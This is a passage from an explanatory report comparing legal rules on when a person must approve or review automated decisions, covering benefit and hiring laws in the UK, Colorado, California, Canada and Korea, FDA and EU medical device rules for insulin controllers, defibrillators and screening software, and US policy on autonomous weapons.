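The United Kingdom loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, though tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation that makes a solely automated decision must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards mostly apply after the decision. An agency could therefore let the program stop payments based on wage records, but it would face stricter limits if the program also read medical files.

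The Act classes a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement "in the taking of the decision". On this wording, a caseworker who reviews the decision a week later provides a safeguard, but the original decision still counts as solely automated.

Colorado has also chosen human review after the decision. Its governor signed a law on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI act, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the company x.AI might delay it.

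The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an organisation to give notice before it uses an automated system to materially influence a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. If the outcome is adverse, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The person may then request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the organisation must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 act had required human review on appeal if it was technically feasible, so it could have required an expensive review that the new bill would not.

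The statute sets no deadline for the review, though the rules that the attorney general must adopt on it by 1 January 2027 could add one. Without a deadline, an employer could reject a job applicant on 1 March, send the explanation on 31 March and begin a review in April, when someone else has already started the job. The reviewer might find that the system misread the applicant's work history, but would have no vacancy left to offer. The law also covers decisions about public benefits, but it places these duties on a "person doing business in Colorado", and it isn't clear that a state welfare agency is one.

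California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to decide on loans, housing, education, jobs or health care. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business must notify consumers before using the technology on them, and they can generally opt out. Those who opt out at that point get a decision made without it. But a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision, so a person may become involved only after the decision is made.

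California's rules don't apply if a qualified person reviews the output and other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. In Colorado, the right to review depends instead on how much the system influenced the outcome. If a human loan officer refuses a loan partly because of a score, the applicant can still ask for a review.

### Health insurers: only a clinician may refuse

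Several US states require a human to decide before a health insurer refuses treatment. The best-known example is California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025. An insurer may use AI or other software in its review, but the software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, meaning whether a patient needs the treatment a doctor has requested. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that. This clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

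The law requires a clinician to decide before software can refuse a scan, but not before it can approve one, because a wrong refusal is more likely to cause lasting injury. A wrong refusal may leave a tumour undetected, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

If the clinician does nothing, the insurer cannot issue the refusal, but the hospital may not go ahead with the scan without the insurer's approval. A pending request can therefore do much the same harm as a refusal. California deals with this by setting separate time limits for the insurer, normally five business days and at most 72 hours in urgent cases. The limits make the insurer decide sooner, but they do not make the clinician spend longer on each file, so a clinician could meet both rules by signing hundreds of refusals in an afternoon.

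SB 1120 also leaves out many refusals. It does not apply when an insurer refuses a treatment because the policy excludes it altogether, and, as a state insurance law, it generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

Two other states, Nebraska and Arizona, require a person to be involved before an insurer denies care on grounds of medical necessity, but only Arizona describes what that person must contribute. Nebraska prohibits insurers from using an algorithm as the sole basis for such a denial, so the person could add very little. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

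### Canada: human decisions for lasting effects

In Canada's federal government, whether a human must act before an automated decision takes effect depends partly on how long the decision's effects last. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal institutions since 2019, with compliance required from April 2020. It covers systems, including simple rules-based programs, that make administrative decisions about clients or assessments related to those decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only support an officer.

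Before using a system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels. The directive's 2023 text describes the levels and their consequences as follows.

| Level | Effects that decisions will often have | Human involvement in each decision | Approval of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | "reversible and brief" | None required | None required |
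| II | "likely reversible and short-term" | None required | None required |
| III | "difficult to reverse" and "ongoing" | Specific points for human intervention, and a human makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | "irreversible and perpetual" | Same as Level III | Treasury Board |

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires an officer to approve every decision at impact Levels III and IV before it takes effect. If the officer is ill, the decision has to wait, and the directive sets no deadline for it. At Levels I and II, the system may decide by itself, and the department must tell clients how to challenge the result.

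The Government of Canada amended the directive in 2025. The draft it circulated beforehand, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It added that humans must review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, so they could not simply sign off on them. At Levels I and II, the draft let people override the system but did not require them to look at any particular case. It also required departments to document overrides and use them to identify problems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still relies on the 2023 wording for the two upper levels. Under the current assessment tool, human involvement increases with the level.

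Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe a model for Canada's employment insurance program, which has to recalculate claims when new information arrives, such as a corrected record from an employer. These recalculations have created about 300,000 tasks a year since 2013. The department trained the model to predict whether a recalculation would raise a claimant's benefit rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The model works on claims that have ended or become inactive. The department can close those with no predicted change, while officers concentrate on the others.

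On an earlier version of the questionnaire, the department answered that the effects were "reversible" and would most likely be "brief", which added one point each. Its answers that there would be little or no impact on rights, health and economic interests also added one point each. It answered no to the questions about vulnerable clients and high stakes, which added no points. The use of personal information, the use of several data sources and the connection to other computer systems added four points each. The total was 30, which put the model at Level I, so no human had to decide before it closed a claim.

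The department did add two human checks, both after the fact. Officers review a random sample of the claims with no predicted change, and they recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. In the worst case the assessment describes, a claimant is entitled to a higher rate but the model wrongly classes the claim as unchanged. The department could correct this error with a payment, so "reversible" is a fair description of the harm. But a claimant who doesn't know that a recalculation was due has little reason to ask for one, and unless the claim is in the sample, the department may never correct the error.

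The department reports that the model identifies claims with no change correctly at a rate of 90 per cent. This could mean that it finds nine out of ten such claims, or nine out of ten claims it puts in this category belong there. If the second reading is right, closing 10,000 claims would leave 1,000 people on the wrong rate, some too low and some too high. The department also had to explain on the form why the effects are reversible and brief. It replied by explaining how the model would reduce the backlog, which doesn't answer the question.

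The questionnaire's total score determines a system's level, and the two questions on reversibility and duration add little to that score, even though the directive's descriptions suggest that a system with irreversible effects belongs at Level IV. The current version, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points in total. Level II begins at 26 per cent of the maximum and Level III at 51 per cent, or about 86 points.

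Irreversible harm does not by itself require a human decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists four answers on reversibility, from "reversible" to "irreversible", and four on duration, from "brief" to "perpetual". If each step adds a point, as the pattern of the scores suggests, moving from the mildest answers to the most serious adds six points. That would raise the employment insurance model's score from 30 to 36, about 21 per cent of the current maximum and still Level I. The comparison is rough because the questionnaire has changed, and an official who called the effects irreversible would probably also report more serious effects on health or income.

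An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's web page on the tool distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration. The current page also lists the context in which the system operates and the risks of its data. This describes the scoring more accurately but makes the link to irreversible harm less direct.

Two scoring rules can lower the level further. Under the tool's instructions, officials who do not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never studied what happens to people after their benefits stop could therefore record the effects as "reversible". The tool also takes 15 per cent off the risk score if the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A system with 95 risk points would start at 56 per cent, in Level III.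 The deduction would reduce this to about 81 points, or 48 per cent, and move the system to Level II, where a human does not have to make the final decision.

For the hypothetical benefit program, the answer on reversibility depends on whether the official counts only the stopped payment or also the lost flat. The question's wording, "impacts resulting from the decision", supports counting the flat, but the department running the program fills in the form.

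Departments can involve people earlier than the directive requires. In a system that automates applications for social insurance numbers, the software never rejects anyone, and an agent reviews every potential rejection, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025). As under California's rule for health insurers, a human has to act only before an unfavourable result. In the disability benefits system described in Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026), software summarises medical and service records, and staff make the final decision on every application, including successful ones.

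### US federal agencies and South Korea: oversight without a moment

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability for "high-impact" AI. It does not specify whether a person has to act before an individual decision takes effect. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or otherwise significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum's stricter rules for such AI also require agencies to test a system and assess its impact before they use it, and monitor it afterwards.

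It is a little more specific about what happens after a decision. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, but it doesn't define "timely" in days. A federal agency could therefore let the benefit program stop payments first and offer an appeal afterwards, unless another law, such as the constitutional rules on hearings, required it to wait.

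South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, doesn't specify when a person must act. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, loan assessment and decisions about public services, must provide for human management and supervision. A company could meet this general duty by having people check decisions before they take effect or monitor the system as it runs.

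Under Korea's data protection law, people can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then normally refrain from applying the decision or have a person redo it. The right has wide exceptions, including for decisions based on consent, a contract or a specific law. Like the GDPR's right to human intervention, it applies only if the affected person invokes it.

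### What counts as a real human decision?

The value of a rule that requires a human to decide first depends on the quality of the human's decision. That quality also affects whether Article 22 applies, because the article covers decisions that are "solely" automated. Guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities require more than a token gesture from the human, who must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch regulator's consultation paper, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), likewise treats a decision as "solely" automated if there is no meaningful human intervention.

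The regulator published its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. For example, a caseworker who checks the benefit program's result only against the employer's wage record will miss the error, because the record lists the yearly bonus as monthly pay. The caseworker has to look at a payslip or call the employer to find it.

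Colorado's definition of meaningful review is the most detailed of the state rules discussed here. The reviewer needs the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, as well as training and enough information to understand the system's output. The reviewer must also consider relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". That last requirement is hard to test from outside. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 stops, of which 50 are wrong, and a caseworker cancels five of the wrong ones. The caseworker has agreed with the program 99.5 per cent of the time but missed 90 per cent of its errors. An inspector who sees only the agreement rate cannot tell whether the program is accurate or the caseworker is missing its errors. Planting errors, as AESIA suggests, or reviewing a random sample a second time would reveal the missed errors.

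Regulators can sometimes show that no human really made a decision. Dastra, a compliance company, reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026 over automated decisions against drivers. The decisions included deactivating drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, without any real human intervention. A deactivated driver can lose their whole income from that day.

A rule that only required an official to decide first would not have prevented the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A risk model selected families for checks, but officials made the decisions. Thousands of families still fell into debt, and the authorities removed more than a thousand children from their homes.

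Token human involvement may leave people worse off than none. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that inadequate human oversight can worsen the impact on the people concerned. This could happen under Article 22 if an agency persuades a court that a caseworker's signature was a real decision, because the claimant then loses the protection against solely automated decisions, including any right to human intervention that came with it. The UK and Californian rules create a similar incentive to add a token reviewer. Colorado largely avoids this, because the claimant keeps the right to a review as long as the system materially influenced the result, even if people signed off on it.

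## When must a clinician or patient act under medical device rules?

Medical device law rarely requires a clinician or patient to act at a particular moment. It mostly requires the manufacturer to satisfy a regulator, or in the EU often a private certification body, that a device is acceptably safe before selling it. The device may then act by itself, sometimes within seconds. For example, an implanted defibrillator can shock a patient's heart without anyone approving the shock, whereas California requires a clinician to decide before a health insurer refuses to cover a scan.

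In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Most moderate-risk devices need FDA clearance, which usually means showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval. Doctors' duty of care to their patients comes from malpractice law and professional rules, since the FDA does not regulate how doctors practise.

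### Software that advises a clinician

Some medical software needs no clearance at all because Congress took it out of the definition of a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 did this by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
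2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

None of the criteria mentions time, but the FDA considers it under the fourth, because a clinician who faces an urgent decision is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. A hurried clinician may follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

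Software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease can fall outside device regulation because the doctor has time to read the underlying guidelines, and the software shows how the patient's details match them and which data are missing. Software that detects signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm is still a device. The FDA distinguishes in the same way between software that recommends care for chronic back pain and software for acute back pain after an accident.

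The time available thus affects whether the FDA regulates the software, but it doesn't oblige the clinician to do anything. If clinicians lack time to check the advice, the software comes under device regulation because the FDA can't rely on them to catch errors. The fourth criterion also concerns only what the developer intends the software to enable, so clinicians must be able to review the advice but don't have to do so. The software therefore doesn't become a device if a doctor accepts a kidney treatment after two seconds.

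The FDA has not said how many minutes of review time are enough. At its public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software predicting a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion because it leaves too little time for review, but that other software predicting harm within 24 hours may meet it. Use in intensive care also doesn't determine whether software meets the criterion.

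Developers therefore have to work out how much time a clinician would have. Suppose a patient needs a drug within 60 minutes of the first warning sign. The software raises an alert after 20 minutes, and the drug takes 25 minutes to prepare and give. That leaves 15 minutes to check the recommendation, which may be plenty if it rests on a single blood result but far too little if it rests on a database of clinical studies. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability tests to find out, but at the briefing it had no specific recommendations on what evidence the tests should produce.

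### What changed in January 2026

Under the September 2022 version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, software for urgent decisions failed the third and fourth of the four criteria. The FDA reasoned that it failed the third because it directed clinicians' judgement instead of supporting it. On 6 January 2026 the FDA stopped considering urgency under the third criterion but kept it in the fourth. It reissued the document on 29 January.

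Software must meet all four criteria to be excluded from the device definition, so software for urgent decisions is still a device. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* concludes that the FDA's position on time is unchanged and has only moved within the document. That is right, but another change in the same revision makes time matter more.

Under the 2022 version, software that produced a single risk score or one specific treatment failed the third criterion, however long the clinician had to review it. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. For example, in 2022 a program that estimated a patient's risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test was a device whether it predicted risk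 over years or only over the next day. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against the long-range version but still regulates the 24-hour one, so enforcement for this program depends on the time available for review.

Critics have questioned whether the FDA may use time as a test. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that Brad Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, attacked the 2022 version for adding a requirement that Congress had not enacted. The objection is stronger against the third criterion, since urgent advice can still be advice. It is weaker against the fourth, because nobody can independently review a recommendation without time to read it. The 2026 revision dropped the time test from the third criterion.

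The change was abrupt. According to the National Law Review, the FDA rejected a petition against the 2022 version in January 2025 and defended several positions that it relaxed a year later. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made the January 2026 changes without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for revisions of this size. The document does not bind the FDA or anyone else, so the remaining time test could change just as quickly.

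### Devices that act by themselves

Some devices treat or diagnose patients without waiting for a clinician. The most developed rules concern physiologic closed-loop devices, which measure something in the body and use the measurement to adjust treatment automatically. Examples include ventilators that change the oxygen supply and pumps that control blood pressure with drugs. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists among their benefits that they can treat patients safely when manual control would be too slow.

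How much a person can do, and when, varies widely between devices.

| Device | Time to harm | Before | During | After | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implantable defibrillator | Minutes | Doctor sets the heart rates and delays that trigger a shock | Staff can usually suspend shocks with a magnet | Doctor reads the device's record and changes the settings | Shocks off only if staff have another defibrillator ready |
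| External defibrillator | Minutes | Rescuer attaches the pads | Rescuer presses the shock button, or clears bystanders before an automatic shock | Ambulance crew takes over | No shock while anyone touches the patient; chest compressions continue |
| Automated insulin delivery | From under an hour to several hours | User and doctor set the doses and limits | User eats sugar, stops the pump or takes manual control | User and doctor review the data | A preset insulin rate, or a pause if glucose is low |
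| IDx-DR eye screening | Usually months or years | Staff select suitable patients and photograph their eyes | Nobody checks the result before the software reports it | Specialist examines patients with a positive result | No result, and referral to a specialist |

Defibrillators treat ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. The patient loses consciousness within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 per cent with each minute that passes without resuscitation or a shock. An unconscious patient can't approve a shock from an implanted defibrillator, and a doctor contacted by phone would probably answer too late. The human decisions therefore come earlier, when the doctor programs the device.

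The 2012 MADIT-RIT trial compared different versions of those settings in 1,500 patients. With ordinary settings, the device waited 2.5 seconds before treating a heart rate of 170 to 199 beats a minute. In one of the other groups it waited 60 seconds, with shorter delays for faster rhythms. The longer delays reduced the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by about three quarters because they gave the heart time to recover by itself. They did not create an objection window, since no person used the extra seconds to decide anything.

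The FDA has approved two versions of the external defibrillator found in stations and offices, and they differ in what happens if the rescuer does nothing. The semi-automatic version analyses the heart rhythm and prompts the rescuer to press a button, without which it gives no shock. The fully automatic version gives a spoken warning and then delivers the shock itself.

Pressing the shock button is a form of prior approval, but it involves little judgment about the diagnosis. The machine has already determined whether a shock could help, and a passer-by can't check that. The rescuer can, however, see whether someone is still holding the patient's arm, which the machine can't reliably detect. This division of work is sensible, although a hesitant rescuer can delay the shock by minutes.

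### One insulin dose, minute by minute

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too little insulin for several hours can cause a dangerous build-up of acids, while too much can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, and a controller uses the readings to adjust an insulin pump.

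In December 2019 the FDA authorised Control-IQ, a controller made by Tandem Diabetes Care, and created a new device category for it. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the category's requirements, now codified at 21 CFR 862.1356. Manufacturers must provide clinical data, show in a human-factors study that users can operate the device safely, and establish a training plan. The regulation does not require anyone to approve each dose.

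A hypothetical error shows what the user can still do. At 2 a.m. a faulty sensor reads 270 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) when the user's true level is a healthy 120. The controller is programmed with a target of 120 and an estimated drop of 50 per unit of insulin, so it orders (270 − 120) ÷ 50 = 3 units. For simplicity, suppose the insulin starts to work after 15 minutes and then lowers glucose by 1 mg/dL a minute.

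| Time | Event | True glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The pump delivers 3 unnecessary units | 120 |
| 02:15 | The insulin starts to work | 120 |
| 02:30 | The sensor recovers | 105 |
| 02:40 | The controller predicts low glucose and stops further insulin | 95 |
| 03:05 | Glucose reaches the alarm threshold | 70 |
| 03:10 | The alarm sounds, after a short sensor delay | 65 |
| 03:15 | The user wakes and understands the alarm | 60 |
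| 03:17 | The user eats glucose tablets | 58 |
| 03:27 | The sugar starts to raise glucose | 48 |
| 03:35 | Without sugar, the user could no longer treat themselves | 40 |

Detection takes 70 minutes, judgement 5 and action 12, a total of 87 minutes. The time to harm is 95 minutes, so the user has 8 minutes to spare. A user who slept through the alarm for another 10 minutes would act too late. The controller responded at 02:40, half an hour before the alarm, but it could only stop new insulin, not remove the 3 units already in the body.

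Nobody can withdraw a delivered insulin dose, but the user can counteract it with sugar, and someone else can give an unconscious user glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Unlike stopping the benefit payment, delivering the dose is immediately irreversible, but its harm can still be prevented for an hour and a half.

Requiring the user's approval before each dose would have stopped this one, because the user was asleep. But with a reading every five minutes, the user could face up to 96 requests in an eight-hour night, and a genuine reading of 270 would go untreated until morning. Approval might not have caught the error during the day, because the user would have seen the same false reading of 270 and needed a finger-prick test to discover the mistake.

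Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* reports the FDA's warning that incorrect doses and delays in delivery can still occur with the approved system. Most current systems also leave larger mealtime doses to the user, who enters the carbohydrates and confirms the dose. Even software that only calculates such a dose for a patient is a device under the FDA's criteria, partly because the decision is time-critical.

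### Alarms, fallback and manual control

A stop button can be dangerous on an insulin pump, even though the AI Act treats one as a way to bring a system to a safe state. Pausing insulin is right when glucose is falling, and the FDA's *Product Classification* includes controllers that temporarily suspend insulin at set thresholds and then resume it. But if the pump stays off all night, the user may need hospital treatment by morning. The regulation for automated controllers therefore requires manufacturers to show that safe therapy continues when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump.

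A device's fallback mode is the state it enters after it detects a fault. In an example from the FDA, a device whose sensor becomes disconnected alerts the user while it continues to deliver the drug at a predetermined rate. So if the user does not respond, delivery continues without the automatic adjustments.

Where a fallback mode depends on a person, the FDA recommends that manufacturers consider the user's reaction time, access to the controls and training, including how long the user needs to prevent a hazardous situation. It also recommends that they verify that users can respond and carry out the expected tasks. This comes much closer than Article 14 of the AI Act to addressing whether a person can act before harm occurs. But the manufacturer still works out the figures for each device, and the recommendation isn't binding.

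The FDA also recommends that fallback modes let the user take over treatment safely. On the Omnipod 5, whose latest algorithm the FDA (2025) cleared in December 2025, the algorithm controls insulin in Automated Mode and is off in Manual Mode. If a nurse has given a drug by hand, a controller with no record of the dose may give it again, so the FDA wants devices to prompt users to enter what they delivered before automatic control resumes.

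Alarms don't always reveal that a patient is getting worse. Suppose a closed-loop pump keeps a patient's blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug. The pressure alarm stays silent because the pressure is normal, although the rising dose would have alerted a nurse adjusting it by hand. The FDA therefore recommends that the device display how much it has delivered and warn users when it approaches its safe limits, for example when it has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected.

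An alert also has to reach someone. Medtronic's software for predicting low glucose has no user interface, according to the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026), and its alerts come through the pump or a phone app. A muted phone could delay the response by more minutes than the prediction gained.

For technical details, the FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) covers alarms, data logging, equipment specifications and testing, and the FDA recommends following its clause on fallback modes. The standard also applies to controllers that use neural networks, according to the scope of the IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007). It is about how manufacturers should develop a controller, so it would not give a nurse a deadline for responding. The IEC warns that classical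 methods of software validation may not ensure acceptable risks under all clinical conditions, which is a reason to doubt how far approval of the system can replace a person who is able to step in.

### A diagnosis without a specialist

A defibrillator acts without a doctor because it must act fast, but the need for speed doesn't explain why IDx-DR does too. This software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, blood vessel damage that can lead to blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

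A specialist could usually review the photographs within days, long before the disease did further damage. The main argument for leaving the specialist out is that, without an automated result, many patients would realistically get no examination. About half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year, according to the FDA's announcement.

The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients, in which the software correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of those without it. If a clinic screened 1,000 people, 200 of whom had more than mild disease, the software would refer about 175 of the 200 and miss about 25 at these rates. It would also refer about 84 people without more than mild disease, whom a specialist could reassure before anyone treated them. The normal procedure provides no human check for the 25 missed patients until their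 next screening a year later, and any sight they lose by then often doesn't return.

The human check therefore follows a positive result, although a false negative is the error that can cause permanent harm. Specialists could find some of the missed patients inexpensively by reviewing a random sample of negative results, much as Canada's employment department samples the claims that its model closes. The FDA instead limited the risk by restricting who may use the test. For instance, it excluded pregnant patients because retinopathy can progress very quickly during pregnancy and a 12-month interval could be too long.

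### Reports, recalls and software updates

Once a device is in use, the law sets deadlines for reporting harm that has happened or nearly happened. A US manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. The limit falls to five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death or serious injury. They must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but serious injuries normally only to the manufacturer. Patients may report problems but don't have to.

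The reporting periods begin when the manufacturer or hospital becomes aware of the event. If an insulin user has a seizure on 1 March and the manufacturer learns of it on 10 March, the report is due by 9 April. In those 30 days, a controller that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes up to 8,640 adjustments for each user. The manufacturer may have to correct the fault much sooner, but not because of the reporting deadline.

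A manufacturer that corrects or removes a product to reduce a risk to health must report the action to the FDA within ten working days of starting it. Most recalls are voluntary, although the FDA can order one if a device could cause serious harm or death. A recall doesn't always require returning the product. In 2024 Tandem, which makes insulin pumps, had to correct a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery. Pumps could shut down earlier than users expected and stop delivering insulin. By mid-April the company had received 224 reports of injuries.

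Investigators need to know whether the device failed or the user missed a warning. The FDA requires insulin controllers to record the commands they issue, malfunctions, lost connections, and alarms with their acknowledgements. A manufacturer could use these records to compare how long real users take to respond with the reaction times it assumed in the design, but the regulation doesn't require it to do so.

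After a software update, the system in use may no longer be the one the FDA cleared. A manufacturer generally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the FDA has also been able to authorise a plan that describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without returning to the FDA each time. The FDA can therefore approve versions that don't exist yet, and the clinician who uses the device has no veto over them.

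### What EU device rules add

The EU's Medical Device Regulation takes the same approach but treats some automatic devices more strictly. It puts closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators in Class III, its highest risk class, if their diagnostic function largely determines the treatment. The United States puts insulin controllers under 21 CFR 862.1356 only in its middle risk class. Before a Class III device goes on sale in the EU, an independent certifier called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence.

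The regulation also requires patient monitors to have alarms for situations that could lead to death or severe deterioration. It doesn't specify how quickly a nurse must answer them. The AI Act's oversight rules, which will apply to AI in these devices from August 2028, don't specify this either.

European reporting deadlines are shorter than the American ones. Manufacturers have at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. They must also normally tell the authorities about a safety correction before making it, but in urgent cases they may correct the device first.

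## Must a person approve each attack by an autonomous weapon?

Neither US policy nor international law has a general rule that a person must approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. US policy allows a commander to make the decisive judgement before launch, after which the weapon may find and strike targets by itself. The law of armed conflict requires soldiers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful, but it does not expressly require anyone to watch the weapon until it strikes. An implanted defibrillator also acts on an earlier decision, but the doctor knows which patient it will shock, whereas a commander may not know which vehicles or people the weapon will find.

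### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule is that these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This rule gives people the power to exercise judgment but does not require them to use it. The directive also requires those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. Neither provision specifies when a person must act.

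The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The US government told United Nations talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the circumstances. It said that judgement means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of the weapon.

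The directive distinguishes between weapons by who selects the target.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | If the operator does nothing after activation | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | The weapon attacks the selected target or group | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | The weapon may keep attacking, but the operator must be able to stop it | Yes, except for certain local defences |
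| Other autonomous | The weapon | The weapon may keep attacking, and the definition does not require an override | Yes, except for some non-lethal uses against equipment |

Semi-autonomous weapons come closest to requiring prior approval, because they may attack only targets that an operator has selected. The weapon may still control when it fires. The operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model, so one decision about a column of 12 tanks can cover 12 strikes.

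Once activated, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", so activation may be the last human decision before someone dies. If the weapon is operator-supervised, its design must let operators intervene and end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". This resembles the condition that a person must have time to detect a problem, judge it and act before the harm is done. But the directive does not define "unacceptable", and its definition of these weapons requires only that operators be able to intervene, not that they keep watching.

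### When the weapon must stop or ask

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. Its clearest rule on timing is that a weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, to look for rocket launchers in an area of 20 square kilometres for 30 minutes. During that time it may attack a launcher there without further approval. After that it must stop or contact the operator, and if no answer arrives because the enemy is jamming the radio, it must stop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not guarantee that the benefit program would stop if nobody responded.

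The protection depends on the limits the commander chooses. The directive sets no maximum time, so a 12-hour limit could be as lawful as a 30-minute one. The rule also does not help if the munition mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher after 10 minutes, because the mistaken attack would still fall within the permitted time and area. The glossary does not define "engagement", so the word could cover the whole search or only the final attack.

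### Senior approval and its exceptions

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement, that its legal review is complete and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

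At both steps, officials approve the system rather than a particular attack. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

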